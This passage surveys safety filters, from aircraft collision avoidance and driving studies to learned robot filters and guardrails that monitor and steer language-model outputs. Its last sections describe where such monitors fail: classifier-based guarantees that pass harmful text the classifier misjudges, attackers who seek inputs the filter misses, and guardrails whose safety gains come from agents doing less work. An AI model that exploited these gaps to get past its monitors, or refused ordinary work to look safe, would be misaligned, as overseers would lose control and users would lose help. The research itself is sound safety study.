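
Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and three radio calls from the instructor did not help. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet per second on average, so taking over even a few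 seconds later would probably have been too late.

This rescue happened in a real emergency, with a pilot aboard and no chance of a second attempt. It is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works in a steep dive, but a single rescue can't establish a failure rate. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if its rate is about one per billion flight hours or lower. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by flying alone would take a fleet about three billion hours without a failure. Tests can't replace the proof, but they can expose a wrong assumption long before that.

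An abrupt, last-moment takeover suits this task because an unconscious pilot has no intentions for it to interfere with. It is less suitable for a racing driver who is awake and trying to win.

### Eighty-three drivers

Oh and colleagues tested whether gentler corrections feel better to the person in control. They recruited 83 volunteers to drive in a realistic racing simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals, on the Silverstone circuit against one computer-controlled car. The drivers formed three groups:

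- Twenty-nine had a "last-resort" filter, which replaced their input completely when the car reached the edge of the learned safe set.
- Twenty-nine had a smooth filter, which chose the action closest to theirs that did not let the safety value fall too fast.
- Twenty-five had no filter.

Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then another five without help. All were told that they might receive AI assistance in the second session, so that the expectation of help would affect the groups equally. Both filters used the same learned safety value and showed their corrections as arrows on the screen.

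| Measure | Smooth filter against no filter | Smooth filter against last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | less often | no significant difference |
| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Sense of control | no significant difference | stronger |
| Felt smoothness | no significant difference | better |
| Satisfaction | higher | higher |
| Lap times | no significant difference | no significant difference |

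With the smooth filter, failures were close to zero. It intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%, but the average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305. Steering, throttle and brake are each measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Drivers evidently minded a few large corrections more than many small ones. Those in the last-resort group reported feeling less in control in the second session than in the first.

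Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control compared with no filter. The data support this less firmly than the improvement over the last-resort filter. With groups this small, the study would fail to detect a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time, and the drivers without a filter reported the highest average sense of control. The two filters also differed in more than timing, because the last-resort filter switched control to a network whose training did not reward smooth driving. A better backup might have felt less abrupt.

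A plausible explanation for the collision result is that the researchers did not train the filter against a hostile opponent, because a filter that guards against the other car swerving into the driver's car would never allow overtaking. They also warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skills. The simulator could not reproduce the forces on a driver's body, so the people who rated smoothness saw the corrections and felt them only through the controls.

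### Early, small and sometimes harmful

Cao and colleagues observe that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how a filter intervenes. Penalties on rapid changes, barrier conditions and the gradual blending in AutoSafe all make corrections gentler. Barrier conditions and blending do this by starting the corrections earlier.

In the car-following model, suppose a car is coasting toward the car ahead at a closing speed of 4 m/s. A barrier filter with γ = 0.1 first brakes when the gap is 15 m, long before an action governor would, but this first braking is only 0.19 m/s². Passengers would hardly notice it, though a driver who had planned to change lanes at 10 m might find it irritating.

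Early corrections can also make a system less safe if the policy already has a good plan. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies policies that keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. As the barrier filter became more aggressive, near-collisions rose towards the baseline rate. The policy had learned to resolve conflicts through sequences of manoeuvres, which the filter kept interrupting because it judged only one step at a time. The paper suggests that training the barrier and the policy together could avoid this problem, which it does not attribute to barrier functions in general.

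It also tests an alternative, which corrects the policy's observations instead of its actions. The filter estimates the worst case consistent with the unreliable position data and passes that to the policy, which responds with the manoeuvres it has learned. This leaves the policy's plans intact, but safety depends on how the policy responds, and the barrier condition no longer limits its actions.

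## Safety filters with learned models, from camera images to language

The filters described so far need a state, a model of the plant and a formula for each limit. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets has none of these. Its cameras can't show the inside of the bag, nobody has accurate equations for a soft bag of loose sweets, and "don't spill" is not an inequality in positions and speeds. Engineers can train neural networks on recorded data to supply all three. The filter then works much as before, but the conditions its safety proof requires are now only estimated.

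### From camera images to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. It works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state.
2. A second network predicts the next latent state from z and the action. Together the two networks form a world model.
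3. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images that people have labelled, is positive for safe states and negative for failures such as a spill. Reinforcement learning then uses ℓ and the world model to estimate a safety value V(z), the worst margin still to come under the best possible actions.
4. While the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent state z′ that the proposed action would lead to. If V(z′) is not above a threshold, a learned backup policy chooses the action instead.

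In theory the threshold could be zero. On the robot it was 0.3, to allow for errors.

The reinforcement learning takes place inside the world model, so the robot spills nothing while learning V. But the recordings must already contain failures, because the world model can't predict kinds of failure that are missing from its data. Of the 1,300 recorded trajectories, 1,000 were random movements. The robot lifted the bag safely in 150 of the others and spilled sweets in the remaining 150.

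The value comes from a discounted version of the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max_u V(z′)}

The discount factor γ is below 1, which stabilises training but makes V too optimistic. Suppose ℓ is +1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. At n steps before the failure, V is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a state seven steps before the failure has a value of +0.04 and counts as safe. With γ = 0.9999, this mistake occurs only in states almost 7,000 steps or more before the failure.

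### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact answer. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based backup policy avoided it 240 times. A policy trained the same way on the exact state avoided it 246 times.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks, so the safety limit could not be expressed as a minimum distance. The comparison method, SQRL, estimates the probability of a future violation and needs a risk threshold set by hand. The table gives the results for 50 starting positions.

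| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

On the real robot, one policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time, but this policy's true spill rate with the filter could still be anywhere from 8% to 55%. A better policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

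The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

Each new constraint also requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this with a filter that takes the constraint as an input. In its robot experiment, an arm sweeps small objects across a table, and the user specifies the forbidden outcome with an image.

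### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A world model makes predictions even for situations unlike any in its training data, and those predictions may look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on data in which a simulated car never enters a certain obstacle. The model predicts that a car driving into the obstacle will jump to a safe place a moment later. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the obstacle is harmless.

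Their system, UNISafe, trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. UNISafe measures this disagreement, u, in a way that separates a lack of data from randomness in the plant itself, and replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Because V looks ahead, the filter steers away from unfamiliar states before it reaches them.

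The threshold ε is chosen by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from held-out data. For a robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues held out 30 recordings and found, for each one, the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps stayed below. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. With at least 90% probability, a new recording of the same kind then has at least 90% of its steps below ε. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar steps that go unnoticed, which matters more for safety.

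In the Jenga test, the robot replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. In a simulated task, the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

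If even the backup action leads somewhere unfamiliar, an extended version of UNISafe halts the robot so that a person can intervene. Halting is reasonable for an arm above a table but would be dangerous for a fast-moving car.

### What the encoder leaves out

A filter can't react to information that its encoder has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a block visible only in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, judged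 both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

Mootz and colleagues also measure how cautious a filter must be with a given latent state. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all of these safe actions to catch every recorded hazard. It would refuse about 96% of safe actions with the planner's latent state and 45% with the separate encoder's. These figures depend on the number of cells, but the separate encoder did better at every setting tested.

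All the filters were calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards on average, and the measured rates were close to that. However, the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Its average stayed near 2% because it rejected nearly all the others.

The separate encoder also helped the planner. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals, but collisions ended 48% of all runs. With the separate encoder's filter, it still reached 72% of reachable goals, and collisions ended 7% of all runs. With the filter on the planner's own latent state, it reached only 39% of reachable goals.

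The 2% bound requires new hazards to resemble those used for calibration, which came from random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave hazards proposed by a planner, which does not act at random, to future work. Even if the bound held, a planner that proposed ten hazards in one run would have up to an 18% chance of getting at least one past the filter, assuming independent errors.

### Advice as a control action

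In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose applying the same kind of filter to the outputs of generative AI. They argue that the consequences of an output depend on what people do with it, so a filter should evaluate the interaction that follows as well as the text. They include people's preferences in the objective and treat critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as constraints that must always hold.

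In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" is harmless as text, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

The child's behaviour is the disturbance. Bajcsy and Fisac want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, but taken literally, no advice would be safe, because the child could ignore every warning. The better sentence also works only if the child can tell which bowls are microwave-safe. The filter therefore needs a realistic bound on how people respond, just as a cruise controller needs one on how hard the leading car brakes.

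### Guardrails that recover

Most guardrails for language models classify an output and block it if it looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built one that also proposes a safe alternative. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates how small the safety margin would get after each possible action. The margin measures an outcome, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget.

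In a simulated driving task, the model steered by choosing among left, straight and right. When ReGuard did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. The success rate was 85% for a version with access to the exact state, 44% for a model trained on another language model's verdicts about single actions, and 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the comparison with GPT-5 is out of date.

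ReGuard was much better at driving than at detecting unsafe actions. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own backup policy would fail to recover.

A flag-and-block guardrail had the lowest failure rate when supervising other models, but only because the simulation stopped whenever the guardrail raised an alarm. It did not help the models reach their goals more often. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the guardrail had learned to recognise only imminent crashes and raised the alarm too late.

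In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by a language model. The failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, it fell less, from 68% to 57%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action. In a shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o and two more than its base model.

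All this training needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action, but Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks for AI agents have no reliable simulator.

### Steering the text itself

Other filters treat the writing of a single response as the plant. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses the language model's internal representation of the latest token (a word or part of one) as the state. A learned value V predicts whether the text will become offensive if the model continues without intervention. If V falls to a threshold, the filter tries small changes to the representation and applies the one that gives the highest V.

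Here the language model itself provides the exact equations of motion. But the model's full state grows with every token, so Karnik and Bansal use a fixed-size summary, which may omit something that matters later. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely token. Chatbots often choose tokens partly at random, which would act as a disturbance.

Barrier functions can also steer language models. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, use safety classifiers on a model's internal states as barrier functions, and report far fewer unsafe responses and successful attacks. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a result that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a valid barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights when the filter controls a single token placed before the prompt. Singh, Singh and colleagues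 (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, object that barrier filters let the text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. They prove that, under stated conditions on the model and the classifier, their own filter keeps a fixed margin between the text and the threshold, and they calculate how large a disturbance this guarantee can tolerate.

These theorems concern the classifier's score, so if the classifier rates a harmful sentence as harmless, the filter can satisfy them and still let the sentence through.

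### When looking ahead does not help

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails that use a language model to predict the consequences of each action and block the action if the prediction is bad. In digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety score of all four agents tested, for example from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Terra. But three of the four completed less of their work, and the average number of tokens per task rose more than sixfold. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent and fell for three.

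The safety gains did not depend on good predictions, since an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues completely inverted the predictions for one agent, its safety score rose from 85 to 90 while its task score fell from 82 to 14.

Another test replaced the predictions with a trial of each action in a separate copy of the environment, but violations still occurred later in the task. Checking each action correctly is not enough if the check ignores whether any safe sequence of actions can follow.

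### How far the analogy holds

The table sets the car-following problem beside a conversation with a chatbot.

| Car following | Dialogue | Not yet checkable |
|---|---|---|
| State: gap and closing speed | The conversation, the outside world, and the user's beliefs and intentions | Whether the text reveals enough about the user and the world |
| Action: acceleration | The next sentence | How the sentence changes what the user does |
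| Disturbance: the leading car's acceleration | The user's response | A bound on that response |
| Constraint: a gap of at least 2 m | The user's critical needs | Whether the learned margin captures them |
| Backup action: full braking | A warning, a question, a refusal or a call to a human | Whether it works from every state in the safe set |

The backup action is the biggest problem for a chatbot. Full braking has a known effect on the gap, but a refusal leaves the child alone with the metal bowl. Without a backup that provably works, nobody can show that a safe set is controlled invariant, so the induction behind the safety proof can't start. Carrying out the selected action exactly is easier for a chatbot than for a car, because the chatbot outputs the very sentence that the filter selects, while worn brakes may deliver less braking than the controller commands.

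### Useful without a guarantee

For these reasons, most of these filters do not guarantee safety. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical assurance only for the detector of unfamiliar predictions. Karnik and Bansal call a harmful response "inevitable" once V falls to zero, but this is true only for the exact V, and their network computes an approximation.

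The practical case for such filters is still strong. Nobody can write a proven filter for a robot handling a bag of sweets, so the realistic alternative is no filter, and without one the robot spilled almost three times as often as with the learned filter. A filter with a measured failure rate is worth having where failures are tolerable and future use resembles the tests. People who attack a chatbot deliberately look for inputs on which its filter fails, so its use then does not resemble the tests.
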